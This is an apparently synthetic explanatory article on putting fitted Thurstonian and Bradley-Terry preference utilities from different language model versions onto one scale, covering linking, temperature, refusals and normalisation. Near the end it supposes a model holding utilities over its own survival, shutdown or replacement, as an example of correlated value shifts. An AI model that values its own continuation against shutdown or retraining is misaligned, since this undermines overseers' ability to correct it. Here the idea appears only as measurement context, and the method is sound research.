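# Putting the utilities of different language model versions on one scale

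## What a fitted utility scale is and why each version has its own

In decision theory, a utility is a number that expresses how much someone prefers an outcome (a described state of the world). A preferred outcome has a higher number. Economists and psychologists have long estimated utilities from people's choices, and since 2025 researchers have done the same with large language models. They repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, then compute the numbers that best reproduce its answers.

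Developers replace their models often, and these utilities can help them check whether a new version still values things the way the old one did. But each version's utilities are on their own scale, because the calculation that produces them doesn't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Suppose that a fall in world poverty has a utility of 1.2 in the old version and 0.8 in the new one. These numbers alone don't show that the new version values the fall less. A temperature of 30 degrees is ambiguous in the same way until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Subtracting one version's utilities from the other's makes sense only after someone has worked out how the two scales relate.

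### How researchers collect the choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that several later studies copy. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself (it receives a kayak, or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's) and others concern the wider world (global poverty falls by 10%, or an asteroid devastates the Earth). They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter. This is a forced choice, since the model cannot answer "neither" or "both the same".

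A language model draws its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between each pair of outcomes twenty times, ten times in each order, and used the share of answers that favoured an outcome as the probability of choosing it.

Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes favour a letter. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o always answered "A", regardless of which option was listed first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000, the model chose the same option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when the format doesn't let it say so directly. Averaging over the two orders turns a constant "A" into a probability of one half for each option. In support of this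 reading, they found that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new answers better than utilities fitted without averaging, across a wide range of models.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers queried 8,965. They began with random pairs, fitted a first set of utilities, and then kept adding pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose outcomes had been compared only a few times. Close pairs are more useful because if a model picks one outcome nineteen or twenty times out of twenty, the answers show which outcome ranks higher but give little information about the distance between them. With a smaller set, an analyst can ask about every pair. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, put all 10,296 pairs from 144 classroom scenarios to GPT-5.1, asking about each pair ten times, five in each order.

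### From choices to numbers

If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its choices would yield only a ranking, and any utilities in the right order would fit them. The values 1, 2, 3 would fit as well as 1, 50, 51. When the answers vary, an outcome chosen over another 55% of the time is presumably closer to it in utility than one chosen over it 95% of the time. To convert these frequencies into distances, an analyst needs an account of why the answers vary.

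A random-utility model supplies one. It treats each outcome's utility as a quantity that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and assumes that on each occasion the option with the higher momentary utility wins. The Thurstonian model is the random-utility model with normally distributed noise. Mazeika and colleagues give every outcome o a utility U(o) drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The mean is what people usually report as "the utility" of the outcome. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins whenever that difference is positive, so

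P(x≻y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where P(x≻y) is the probability of choosing x over y and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the means are equal the formula gives one half. As x pulls ahead the probability climbs towards 1.

Fitting adjusts each outcome's mean and variance, 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fit on pairs they had held back. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted the favoured outcome in 92.0% of those pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to a simulated coin-flipper's answers. The single scale therefore describes much of that model's behaviour.

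The model is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he assumed that a specimen strikes the same judge a little differently each time. He called the spread of those impressions the specimen's "discriminal dispersion", which is the σ in the formula above. His general law also allows the impressions of two specimens to be correlated, as when a judge in a generous mood marks both up. He thought it safe to ignore this correlation for complex material like handwriting, and the same simplification is used in the language-model work, where the impressions are assumed to be independent.

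The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each outcome a positive "worth" π and, in the form that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) uses in its review of the field, sets

P(x≻y) = πx / (πx + πy).

An outcome with twice the worth of its rival wins two times in three. If we write each worth as π = e^η, the probability depends only on the difference ηx − ηy, and η has the same role as μ in Thurstone's model. Bradley-Terry is also a random-utility model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes the standard construction, which adds independent noise to each option's utility and chooses the option with the higher total. Choice probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but skewed. The two models differ mostly in the shape of the curve that links distance to probability. Everything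 below holds for both, with Thurstone's model as the example.

### Why the zero and the unit are free

Choose any positive number a and any number b. Replace every mean μ by aμ + b and every standard deviation σ by aσ. The top and the bottom of the fraction in the Thurstonian formula become

(aμx + b) − (aμy + b) = a(μx − μy)

√(a²σx² + a²σy²) = a√(σx² + σy²)

The b disappears in the first line, and the a cancels when one line is divided by the other, so every choice probability stays the same. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) applies the same argument to a more general model and concludes that the model is unidentifiable without constraints, because infinitely many sets of parameters explain the same choices equally well. Asking more questions does not help, since these sets all give the same probability for every possible answer.

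The zero and the unit of a utility scale have to be chosen. Thurstone set zero at the position of one specimen and used that specimen's dispersion as the unit. A common choice of zero today is the average. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 separate Thurstonian fits, one for each combination of a language model and a subject area, each centred so that its utilities average zero. Zero is then the average of the outcomes on the list, so one model has a different zero in each subject area. A negative utility on such a scale means that the outcome is below that average, not that the model regards it as bad. Showing that a model regards an outcome as bad requires a natural zero, which has to be found by other means. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work on the wellbeing of AI systems in which Ren and colleagues needed a separate technique to locate an absolute zero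 point before they could call a utility positive or negative.

The unit is also a choice. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that assigns some errors higher costs than others, derives those costs from a Bradley-Terry fit. It fixes the origin by subtracting the median, then sets the median item's cost to 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. The comparisons cannot determine whether that cost should be 2 or 20.

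### Why setting the noise to 1 does not give two versions the same unit

The usual way to fix the unit in the Thurstonian model is to set the noise, σ, to 1. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does this because multiplying all the parameters by a constant changes nothing. This works within one fit, since the proof allows only a = 1 when σ must equal 1, so the unit is no longer free.

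Even here, a "noise of 1" can mean more than one thing. Thurstone's simplest case gives every outcome the same noise and makes that noise the unit, so the difference between two outcomes has a noise of √2. An equally valid convention makes the noise of the difference the unit. If one outcome in a pair wins 69% of the time, the gap between the two is 0.71 by the first convention, 0.50 by the second, and 0.81 in a Bradley-Terry fit. An analyst who took the old version's utilities from a research group using the second convention and the new version's from a group using the first could find that every gap had grown by about 40% when no choice had changed. Fitting both versions with the same software avoids this problem.

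It does not cure the deeper trouble, which is that each fit uses a different noise as its yardstick. Imagine a common scale, which nobody can observe, on which every outcome has the same value v for the old version and for the new one. The old version's answers scatter with noise s_old and the new version's with noise s_new. Setting the noise to 1 in each fit amounts to dividing by it, so the fitted utilities are

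u_old = v / s_old and u_new = v / s_new.

If the new version answers with half the noise, all its utilities come out twice as large, even though its values are the same as the old version's. One unit on the new scale then represents half the difference in value that one unit on the old scale does.

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone defined this unit as the spread of a judge's impressions of one standard stimulus. He later called the unit of his law "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, meaning that it did not depend on any physical measurement. This let him scale handwriting without measuring it physically, but it makes two judges harder to compare. A steady judge and an erratic one will produce scales with different units even if they hold the same opinion of every specimen.

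With the noise at 1, a version's decisiveness, meaning how far its choice probabilities lie from one half, sets the unit. Decisiveness can differ a great deal between versions of one model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fitted Thurstonian utilities over the same 500 items to different checkpoints (saved states) of a model, and scored each fit from 0, when every choice is a coin toss, to 100, when every choice is certain. Qwen3-14B, an open model, scored 65.3. After further training on synthetic documents, its score fell to an average of 33.4, which the researchers interpreted as damage from the training. In a fit with the noise at 1, a general loss of decisiveness moves all the utilities closer together, even if the model's order of preference stays the same.

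The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter to someone who studies one model at a time. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits Bradley-Terry to each language model separately to rank that model's values, and a ranking is the same whatever the zero and the unit. The choice becomes a problem when someone compares the sizes of the numbers across fits.

### An example with five outcomes

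A small invented case shows how the trouble looks in practice. Five outcomes, A to E, go to an old and a new version of a model. (The letters now name outcomes and have nothing to do with the option labels in the prompt.) The unit is the noise of the difference, so the formula shrinks to P(x≻y) = Φ(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the fitted utility. The fits give these numbers:

| Outcome | Old version | New version | New minus old |
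|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| B | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The utilities in the columns can be converted back into choice probabilities. The old version chooses D over C with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and the new version with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. The probability of choosing E over C falls from 0.84 in the old version to 0.50 in the new one. Both versions choose E over A with probability 0.98, because the utility gap is 2 in each.

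The new column starts as the old one with every number doubled, giving −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This is what happens when a version becomes twice as decisive but keeps its values. E alone then drops from 2 to 0. That drop is the example's only value shift, which is a change in an outcome's utility relative to the other outcomes that a change of zero or unit can't account for. E has lost 2 in the new version's units, or 1 in the old version's.

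Simple subtraction, in the last column, instead makes four of the five outcomes appear to have changed. A seems to have fallen by as much as E, although A has kept its place relative to B, C and D. The unchanged choice between E and A is also misleading. E's fall made it less attractive relative to A, but the rise in decisiveness widened all the gaps, and the two effects cancel in this pair.

An analyst sees only the two middle columns, not the recipe. A quite different history would have produced the same numbers, one in which decisiveness stayed the same, A, B and E lost value, and D gained some. Both histories imply the same probability for each of the ten pairs in each version, so asking the two versions about the same pairs a thousand more times would make the columns more precise but would not show which history is correct. To decide, the analyst needs an assumption or evidence from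 outside the two fits.

### Linking, equating and anchors

Linking is the name for the step that is missing. It means finding the slope and the intercept that carry one version's utilities onto the other's scale:

old utility in new units = slope × old utility + intercept.

A straight line is enough because the proof above left only a multiplication and a shift free. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way, with a slope of 1.8 and an intercept of 32. In the example, the correct link has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. It turns the old column into −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and subtracting these values from the new column leaves zero everywhere except at E, which shows a fall of 2. The intercept is 0 only because the example puts C at zero in both versions, which two real fits may not do.

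The terms linking and equating come from educational testing. An exam board that writes a new exam each year has to decide whether a 60 this year is as good as a 60 last year, when the exams may differ in difficulty and the candidates in ability. Equating is the strictest kind of linking, and it makes scores on the two exams interchangeable. The utilities of two language model versions will rarely meet that standard, because the versions may value some outcomes differently and answer with different amounts of noise.

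An analyst can find the slope and the intercept by using anchor outcomes, which are outcomes that the analyst presents to both versions and assumes have kept their value. Thermometer makers used freezing and boiling water in the same way. If the fits had no error, two anchors at different points on the scale would be enough to find the two unknowns. In the example, any two of A, B, C and D give the right slope and intercept, but a pair that includes E does not.

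An anchor outcome cannot be checked as directly as the boiling point of water at a given pressure, and identical wording does not guarantee that it means the same thing to both versions. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their prompts describe a piece of news without saying what the world was like before, so each model fills in its own background, which is why they call utilities from different models "not perfectly comparable". A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the news that it has been. The researchers saw little distortion from this in practice, though they thought a shared baseline would strengthen future comparisons. The problem is separate from the free zero and unit, and a correct link would not remove it. If the new version had learned of a cure during its training and the old one had not, the utility of that outcome could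 drop even if both versions cared equally about cancer. An analyst who had used it as an anchor would then apply the wrong slope and intercept to every other outcome.

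## How a version's consistency sets the unit of its scale

With the noise held at 1, the more decisive of two versions gets larger distances between outcomes, even when both have the same relative preferences. Each distance is the probit of the choice probability, the number that Φ converts into that probability. An outcome that wins 60% of the time is 0.25 units above its rival, and one that wins 90% of the time is 1.28 units above. In the example, A is three times as far below D as C is in both versions, but the new version's distances are twice as large.

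Marketing researchers met the same problem when they compared groups of customers. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns that a coefficient can be large because people prefer a product more often on average, or because they choose more decisively. Its evidence comes from one person who clicked on the redder of two coloured boxes thousands of times. The person chose wrongly 9% of the time when the two colours were up to 60 steps apart on a 255-step scale, and 50% of the time when the pairs came from a set of colours that the person tended to confuse. The person's eyesight was the same in both experiments, so the difference came from the pairs. An average of how confidently a version chooses likewise depends on the questions, so it can be compared between versions only if both have answered the same ones.

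### Larger models choose more confidently

Mazeika and colleagues measured this average for 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They plotted it against each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that more capable models chose more confidently and gave steadier answers when the same comparison was presented differently. They interpret this as growing completeness, which means having a preference between any two outcomes.

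Greater capability alone will probably make a new version's fitted utilities more spread out than the old version's. If zero is set at the average outcome, outcomes above it will appear to have gained value and outcomes below it to have lost value. An analyst who subtracted the raw numbers could conclude that the new version had become more extreme in all its values. The evidence that capability has this effect is indirect, because Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes and families rather than successive versions of one model. Further training can also reduce decisiveness, and it halved Qwen3-14B's score.

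Several things besides the model's preferences affect how decisive it looks, and an analyst can control or measure some of them.

### Sampling temperature

Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. Temperature is a setting that determines how strongly the choice favours high-scoring tokens. If the model answers with a single letter, and z stands for the logit of each letter, then

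ln( P("A") / P("B") ) = (z_A − z_B) / T

where T is the temperature. The left side is the log-odds of answering "A", and the temperature simply divides it. Suppose a model chooses one outcome 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it will choose that outcome 98.8% of the time, and at 2 only 75% of the time, although the model itself hasn't changed.

A Bradley-Terry fit measures utility in log-odds, so halving the temperature doubles every distance, and a linear link can correct for this exactly. In a Thurstonian fit the correction is only approximate, because the distances grow by different factors. If one option is chosen over another 60% of the time, halving the temperature doubles the distance between them from 0.25 to 0.50, but at 90% the distance grows only from 1.28 to 2.25.

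Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most of their experiments and checked whether other temperatures would have changed the results. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that temperature barely affects the relative positions of the outcomes. It doesn't show whether temperature affects the unit, because multiplying one set of utilities by a positive constant leaves the correlation the same. For example, the new utilities of A to D are twice as large as the old ones, and the correlation between the two sets is exactly 1.

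The unit matters when comparing results from different studies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes utilities collected at a temperature of 0 and says that this setting matches the earlier procedure, but Mazeika and colleagues report a temperature of 1 for that procedure. At 0 a model always gives the higher-scoring letter, so each order of the options has one fixed answer. If the model favours the letter "A", it picks "A" in both orders whenever its preference between the outcomes is weaker than that bias, which produces a tie. All other pairs are unanimous. The distances between utilities then depend largely on which pairs tie, so the strength of the letter bias helps set the unit, much as random noise does at a temperature of 1.

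The division rule also fails when a model reasons before it answers. Its reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time it writes the letter, so the randomness lies in which line of reasoning it followed. Suppose a model begins with one of three considerations, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to the answer "A" and the other two always lead to "B", so the model answers "B" 60% of the time. If the three openings are single tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes their probabilities to about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The share of "B" falls to 53%, whereas the division rule predicts a rise to 69%. At a temperature of 0, the model always starts with the first consideration and answers "A". Lowering the temperature has reversed the preference, which a change of unit cannot do. An analyst who compares reasoning models should therefore collect both versions'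 answers at the same temperature rather than convert them afterwards.

### Replies that carry no preference

Some replies don't show which outcome the model prefers. The model can refuse to choose, or write a paragraph from which the software can't extract a letter. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman counted each such reply as half a vote for each option. A model that gives the same letter in both orders also splits its votes evenly, because the letter refers to a different option each time.

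Let q be the share of these replies and P the probability of choosing x over y in the rest. The observed probability is

P′ = (1 − q)P + q/2.

With q = 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.78, and its probit falls from 1.28 to 0.77. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.57, and its probit falls from 0.25 to 0.18. The longer distance shrinks by about 40% and the shorter one by about 30%. P′ cannot exceed 0.85, however strong the preference, so no distance can exceed 1.04.

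Because the compression is uneven, no linear link can undo it. Suppose the old version always answers clearly, 30% of the new version's replies are unusable, and the two have identical preferences when they do answer. An analyst who estimates the slope from close pairs will multiply the old distances by 0.70. A pair in which the old version chooses one option 90% of the time should then have a distance of 0.89 in the new version, but the observed distance is 0.77. The gap looks like a small change in values at the end of the scale, but it comes entirely from the unusable replies.

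The distortion is worse if the unusable replies are concentrated on certain outcomes. Suppose a developer trains the new version to refuse comparisons between the lives of people from different countries. The half votes from these refusals will pull those outcomes towards whatever they were compared with and leave the rest of the scale unchanged. It would look as if the new version had become indifferent between countries.

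Anyone who has kept the raw replies can correct this by dropping the unusable ones or by solving the equation for P, which gives (P′ − q/2)/(1 − q). It is less clear whether to correct for a model that always answers "A". If that answer expresses indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues believe, the half votes carry information and should stay. They also found that larger models do this less often, so part of the rise in confidence may come from larger models giving definite answers to questions that smaller ones answered with a fixed letter.

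A mild lean towards one position does much less harm. In the colour experiment, the person chose the box labelled A about 60% of the time, even though each box was redder equally often. The paper suggests left-eye dominance or an easier mouse movement as reasons. With a lean of that size, averaging over both orders shortens the distances for both the 60% and 90% pairs by about 3%. A linear link can absorb that because the lean acts like a little extra noise.

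### Unanimous choices

When a model chooses x over y every time, its answers set no upper limit on the distance between them. The likelihood of twenty wins out of twenty is Φ(d)²⁰, where d is the distance. This keeps rising as d grows, so no value of d makes the answers most probable, which is what maximum-likelihood fitting looks for. Comparisons with other outcomes often solve the problem, because the model may give mixed answers when it compares each of x and y with some third outcome. But if the outcomes fall into two groups and the model always chooses any member of one over any member of the other, the estimated distance between the groups is infinite.

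Software keeps the distance for a unanimous pair finite by clipping the probabilities or by adding a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme utilities towards the centre. The distance then depends on the clipping rule or the prior. It is 2.33 if the software caps probabilities at 0.99, and 3.09, about a third longer, if the cap is 0.999.

The number of repetitions also affects the distance between two options. One common rule adds half a vote to each side. Twenty wins out of twenty then become 20.5 out of 21, which gives a distance of 1.98, while ten out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, which gives 1.69. Under this rule, two options with a unanimous preference between them would be about 15% closer together in Autenrieth's study, which has ten answers per pair, than in that of Mazeika and colleagues, which has twenty.

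Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) show in *Discrete choice models* how extreme such estimates can become. They analysed a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile, who chose the most and least important of several reasons for not monitoring their coastal management areas. In the fit for the most consistent respondents, the coefficient for one reason was −73, while all the others were between −1.3 and 1.3. They explain that any sufficiently large negative number would have fitted about as well, because the predicted probability of choosing that reason was already close to zero.

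This problem grows as models improve, since more decisive models produce more unanimous pairs. A cap can also hide the improvement at one end of the scale. If a pair moves from 0.99 in the old version to 0.9999 in the new one, a cap of 0.99 leaves its distance at 2.33, while the distances between close outcomes still grow. A single slope then does not fit both the stretched middle of the new scale and its fixed ends.

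Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a fit, will not reveal any of this. Zhou and Ackerman required each of their 28 fits to predict the favoured outcome in at least 85% of held-out pairs, and the average was 94.4%. That is a sensible check on the ranking but not on the unit, because doubling all of a model's utilities would not change the accuracy.

### The Swait and Louviere test

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for deciding whether two sets of choices differ only in scale. It compares log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed answers are under a fitted model. The test can be applied to two versions of a language model as follows.

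1. Fit each version separately and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both versions together with one common set of utilities u and a relative scale factor λ. The old version chooses x over y with probability Φ(u(x) − u(y)), and the new one with probability Φ(λ(u(x) − u(y))). A λ of 2 means that the new version is twice as decisive.
3. Compare the two results. The joint fit is more restricted, so its log-likelihood cannot be higher. If the versions really share their utilities apart from scale, twice the drop follows a chi-squared distribution. A drop too large for that distribution means that the preferences differ by more than a scale factor, and the test stops.
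4. If common utilities survive, fit both versions again with λ held at 1. Another large drop means that the scales differ.

The degrees of freedom for the first comparison are the number of parameters in the separate fits minus the number in the joint fit. With K outcomes, fixed noise and one outcome's utility set to zero, each version has K − 1 free utilities, so the separate fits have 2(K − 1) parameters. The joint fit has K parameters, which are K − 1 utilities and one scale factor, so the difference is K − 2. The second comparison has one degree of freedom, for λ. A fit that also estimates a separate variance for each outcome, as Mazeika and colleagues' does, needs a different count.

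The order of the steps matters because an analyst who began by requiring both equal utilities and equal scale would often reject the two together without knowing which was wrong. If the versions don't have common utilities, a test of equal scale has no clear meaning, because no single λ describes the difference between them.

Davis and colleagues ran these comparisons on the Chilean survey, which listed seven reasons. One set contained the choices of the most important reason, and the other contained the choices of the least important.

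| Fit | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 12 | −852.05 |
| Common utilities, free scale factor | 7 | −855.25 |
| Common utilities, equal scale | 6 | −863.46 |

Twice the first drop is 6.4, below the threshold of 11.07 for five degrees of freedom at the usual 5% level, so the test does not reject common utilities. Twice the second drop is 16.4, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the test rejects equal scale. The estimated scale factor for the least-important choices was 0.37. Taken at face value, these results mean that the fishers had the same preferences in both tasks but were much less consistent when they picked the least important reason.

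The running example has five outcomes and so three degrees of freedom. If E is left out, doubling the old utilities gives the new ones. Common utilities then hold with a λ of 2, and with enough answers the second comparison rejects equal scale. If E is included, no single λ fits, because the distance between C and D has doubled while the distance between C and E has gone from 1 to 0. With enough answers, the first comparison rejects common utilities. The analyst then knows that something other than scale has changed, but not which outcome is responsible.

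Passing the test is weaker evidence of common preferences than it seems, because noisy answers are compatible with almost any preferences. Davis and colleagues show this with a survey about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, in which they separated 68 people who seemed to have answered at random from the other 250. The hypothesis that the two groups had the same preferences still narrowly passed, with a statistic of 8.34 against a threshold of 9.49. It passed because the fitted scale factor for the random group was about 0.00000002, which shrank all of that group's preferences to almost nothing.

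Their second case is harder to notice than an absurd scale factor, because nothing in the output looks wrong. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four, while the second chose more noisily and placed no value on two of them. The two groups still easily passed the test for common preferences, with a statistic of 0.02 against a threshold of 7.81, and the estimated scale factor was a plausible 0.32. A new version of a language model could pass in the same way if its choices had become noisier and some outcomes no longer affected them.

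The Chilean result also looks weaker. When Davis and colleagues allowed for groups of respondents with different consistency, they found that 75% of respondents gave no useful information in their least-important choices. For most people, "the same preferences with more noise" was indistinguishable from random answering. They recommend reporting each group's scale factor and rescaled preferences. They add that the precision of the scale factor matters more than its size, because an uncertain factor makes all the rescaled preferences uncertain.

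With language models the opposite danger is more common, because answers are easy to collect. The 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues used, at twenty answers each, come to nearly 180,000 answers per model. With that much data, the first comparison will detect differences too small to matter. It will also reject common utilities when half votes or a cap on probabilities have distorted one of the scales, even if the two versions have identical preferences. An analyst should therefore clean the replies first, then check how far individual outcomes depart from the joint fit as well as whether the comparison rejects common utilities.

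### The dispute over separating scale from taste

Even a convincing pass depends on the convention that any proportional change in all the distances is a change in scale. The new version's preferences might instead have all become twice as strong. Economists who study human choices have argued for years over whether data can distinguish these explanations.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* for modelling scale explicitly. Standard models let people differ in how much they care about each feature of a product. To these they added a personal scale factor, which multiplies all of a person's weights by the same amount. They fitted models with and without this factor to ten data sets, on subjects ranging from medical procedures to pizza delivery. On two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, a model with the factor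 scored best in all ten. It better described both people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people who choose almost at random. If consistency differs this much between people, a model that leaves this out will count some of the differences as differences of taste.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people probably differ in consistency but deny that random coefficients models can measure these differences. In the formula for the choice probability, the scale α always multiplies the preference weights β, so the data determine only the product αβ. A model with a separate random scale may fit better simply because multiplying two random quantities allows more varied distributions.

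The test used 17,020 choices between routes that differed in travel time and cost, made by 2,197 people in Denmark. Adding a random scale factor to a model in which everyone had the same tastes improved the log-likelihood by 1,121, a very large gain for one extra parameter. But that model had no other way to describe differences between people, so the scale factor would have captured differences in taste too. Adding the factor also lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time from about 38 kroner to less than 9.

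Hess and Rose then compared models with and without a separate scale factor, using distributions that made the two equally flexible. One model had a single joint distribution for the weights on time and cost, and the other split the weights into a scale factor and tastes. Their log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45, with five parameters each. Hess and Rose attribute the difference to simulation error, so the fit gives no evidence for the split.

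Fiebig and colleagues had already conceded that a difference in the size of the noise is observationally equivalent to a proportional change in all of a person's weights. They argue that scale is a simple and useful description of a common pattern. The ten data sets support that, but they do not show that noise causes the pattern. Davis and colleagues, writing after Hess and Rose, still recommend allowing for scale, because a model that assumes equal noise will distort the estimated preferences whenever the noise differs.

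Comparing two versions of a language model avoids part of this dispute. Hess and Rose criticize scale factors that vary randomly between people for unknown reasons. They exempt work that ties scale to something measured, such as Swait and Louviere's, but warn that such a scale factor can still absorb differences in taste. An analyst always knows which version gave an answer, and can also set the temperature, count the refusals and record how often the model chose the same letter after the options swapped places. Nobody can do this as neatly with human respondents.

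Those measurements can explain some differences in decisiveness, but not necessarily all. Suppose both versions answer with a single letter at the same temperature, with no refusals and no letter bias, and every distance between utilities is still twice as large in the new version. The new version may be less noisy, or its preferences may all be twice as strong, and the analyst cannot tell which by asking more pairwise questions.

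## What happens when each version is normalised on its own

Asking more pairwise questions doesn't reveal the missing unit, so analysts often normalise instead. They rescale each version's utilities separately to have the same average, spread or endpoints, then subtract one set from the other. Normalisation requires no knowledge of any particular outcome, and some forms of it work exactly when the versions differ only in zero and unit. If E had kept its value in the example, dividing each version's utilities by their own spread would have shown no change in any outcome's utility.

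When values have really shifted between versions, normalising each version on its own can make the shift appear in the wrong place. Every normalisation fixes a slope and an intercept, so it implies a link between the versions' scales even if the analyst never writes it down. The table shows the links that four common normalisations imply in the example, with the correct link in the last row.

| Method | Slope | Intercept | A | B | C | D | E |
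|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at the mean | 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Set A to zero | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Stretch to 0–1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.25 | −0.33 |
| Standardise | 1.44 | −0.4 | −0.15 | +0.12 | +0.39 | +0.67 | −1.02 |
| Correct link | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last five columns give each outcome's apparent change, in fractions of the full range for the 0–1 stretch, in standard deviations for standardising, and in the new version's units for the other rows. D kept its value, but all four shortcuts show it rising.

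### What each shortcut assumes

Centring subtracts a version's average utility from all its utilities. This is right only if the listed outcomes have the same average value for both versions and the two scales already have the same unit. Neither condition holds in the example. E's fall pulls the new average down to −0.4, so centring raises every new utility by 0.4, but it doesn't correct for the doubled decisiveness. As a result, A appears to have fallen as far as E, even though its value didn't change.

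Setting one outcome to zero subtracts that outcome's utility from all the others. Some statistical software does this by default with the first outcome on the list. The method assumes that the chosen outcome kept its value and, again, that the units are equal. With A at zero, E seems not to have changed, while B, C and D seem to have gained. With C at zero, the result is the same as the plain subtraction in the first table. A and C both kept their values, so either was a sound choice of zero, and the errors come from assuming equal units.

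The value of an outcome such as "nothing changes", which may look like a natural zero, can also shift between versions. A version that believes the world is in a bad state may value the status quo less than one that believes things are going well. Even a stable zero would leave the unit undetermined.

The 0–1 stretch subtracts the lowest utility and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. It assumes that the two versions' worst outcomes are equally bad and their best outcomes equally good. In the example, the old version's best outcome is E and the new version's is D, so the method gives E in the old version the same value as D in the new one. As a result, D appears to rise three quarters as much as E falls.

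The stretch works well if the endpoints are stable. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth outcome, F, with a utility of 3 in the old version and 6 in the new one. F's utility has doubled like those of A to D, so its value hasn't changed. A and F are now the endpoints in both versions, so the stretch shows a change only in E.

But the endpoints are often the least reliable utilities in a fit. If a version chooses its favourite outcome every time, the software's cap or prior determines how far that outcome lies above the rest. An error in either endpoint changes the normalised utility of every outcome between them. For example, if a cap held F at 4 instead of 6 in the new version, C would appear to rise by 0.08 and D by 0.13.

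Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It assumes that the values of the listed outcomes have the same mean and spread in both versions. In the old version's units, E's fall reduced the spread from 0.71 to 0.51. Standardising treats this narrowing as a change of unit, so it gives a slope of 1.44 instead of 2.

### Standardising treats every outcome as an anchor

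An analyst who knew that E had moved could compute the mean and standard deviation of A to D alone in each version. Matching these across versions gives the correct link, with a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. Standardising does the same calculation with E included, so it uses every outcome as an anchor, even those whose values the analyst is trying to check.

Both sets of standardised utilities average zero, so the changes between them add up to zero. If one outcome falls, others must appear to rise. E appears to fall by 1.02, and the other four outcomes appear to rise by a combined 1.02, even though none of them changed in value.

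A shift in one outcome distorts the others less when the list is longer. With 500 outcomes, as in the work of Mazeika and colleagues, a fall of 2 in one outcome's utility lowers the average by only 0.004, so a few isolated shifts would hardly affect the normalised utilities of the other outcomes.

Shifts that move a whole group of outcomes in the same direction are more serious. Suppose a developer trains a new version to care less about its own survival, and 100 of the 500 outcomes concern shutdown or replacement. The utilities start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both across the full list and within those 100 outcomes, and each of the 100 then falls by 2. The overall mean drops by 0.4 and the standard deviation rises to 1.28. After standardising, an unrelated outcome that stayed at 0 appears to have risen by 0.31, one that stayed at −2 appears to have risen by 0.75, and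 one that stayed at 2 appears to have fallen by 0.13. An analyst could easily misread these changes as evidence that the new version had become more tolerant of bad outcomes.

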